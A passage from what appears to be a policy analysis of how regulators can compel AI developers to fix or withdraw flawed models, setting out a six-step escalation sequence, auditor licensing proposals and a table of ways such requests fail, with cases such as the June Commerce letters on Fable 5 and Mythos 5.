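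Independent testers need protection from the companies they test. Bullock warns that auditors paid by developers will compete to cause them the least trouble. He therefore favours letting a regulator license auditors and revoke their licences, as an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have done. That draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, says an attorney general could then ask a court to block the model, but concedes that the tests needed to call a system safe do not exist yet.

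Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, suggests in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would move testing away from the launch date, when companies are in the greatest hurry. A regulator with recent results could tell within hours whether a reported flaw was new.

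The critics' case is strong against the power Commerce used in June but much weaker against a power with a published standard. The FDA's power over food has one, and the agency has used that power rarely and, if anything, too late. Commerce has published no standard, so only its own judgment limits how often it uses the letters.

### An order of escalation

The disputes suggest a sequence that gets most of the benefit of a strong power before anyone has to use it.

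1. Ask privately and send the evidence. The request should name the exact model, include the test that shows the flaw, and set a deadline in days. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes and no details on 12 June.
2. Test whatever fix the developer offers. The regulator's staff should try variations on the reported technique as well as the technique itself.
3. Send a dated formal request that cites the law and the penalty. Kasel and USPlabs recalled their products within a week of such a letter.
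4. Tell the cloud providers, app stores and large customers, and then the public, in as much detail as is safe.
5. Order an interim measure limited to the users, countries or features that the evidence concerns, with an expiry date and a hearing within days.
6. Make the order final, or let the model return under published conditions.

A regulator facing an emergency can't go through all six steps. Judge Corcoran's test for an imminent hazard in the phenformin case is a workable rule for when to go straight to the interim measure. In June, US officials went from a request to an order within a day and tested the fix only afterwards. The Commission has moved more slowly, and by early December it had not reached the first step with any developer.

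### How requests fail, and the early signs

| Failure | Early signs | Closest case | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce the request | The letter cites no penalty; the developer has no local office or sales, or denies that the law applies | DeepSeek in Berlin | Go to hosts, app stores and business customers |
| The order is too broad | The developer can't tell whom it covers; it names products that the evidence doesn't concern | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limit it to specific users or features |
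| The regulator accepts an untested fix | The model returns before any outsider has tested it; tests cover only the reported prompts | Grok's image tool | Test variations, and keep the power to reimpose the order |
| The developer releases the same model under another name | A "new" model appears within weeks, with nearly identical test scores | None documented for AI | Cover any model built from the same weights |

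Exemptions issued soon after an order are another sign that it was too broad. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Until then, the order had kept some of Anthropic's staff away from the models whose safeguards the company was trying to improve.

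The hardest failure to prevent is a developer re-releasing the model under another name, because a product's name identifies a model poorly. According to the Harvard Law Review, the June letter listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name, so Anthropic's lawyers could have argued that it didn't cover a slightly retrained version with a new name. An order that covers only one exact set of weights has the same gap, since a few hours of further training would change them. Safer wording covers the named model and anything built from its weights until tests show that the new version no longer has the problem. Regulators would then need enough technical staff to test every update the developer wants to release.
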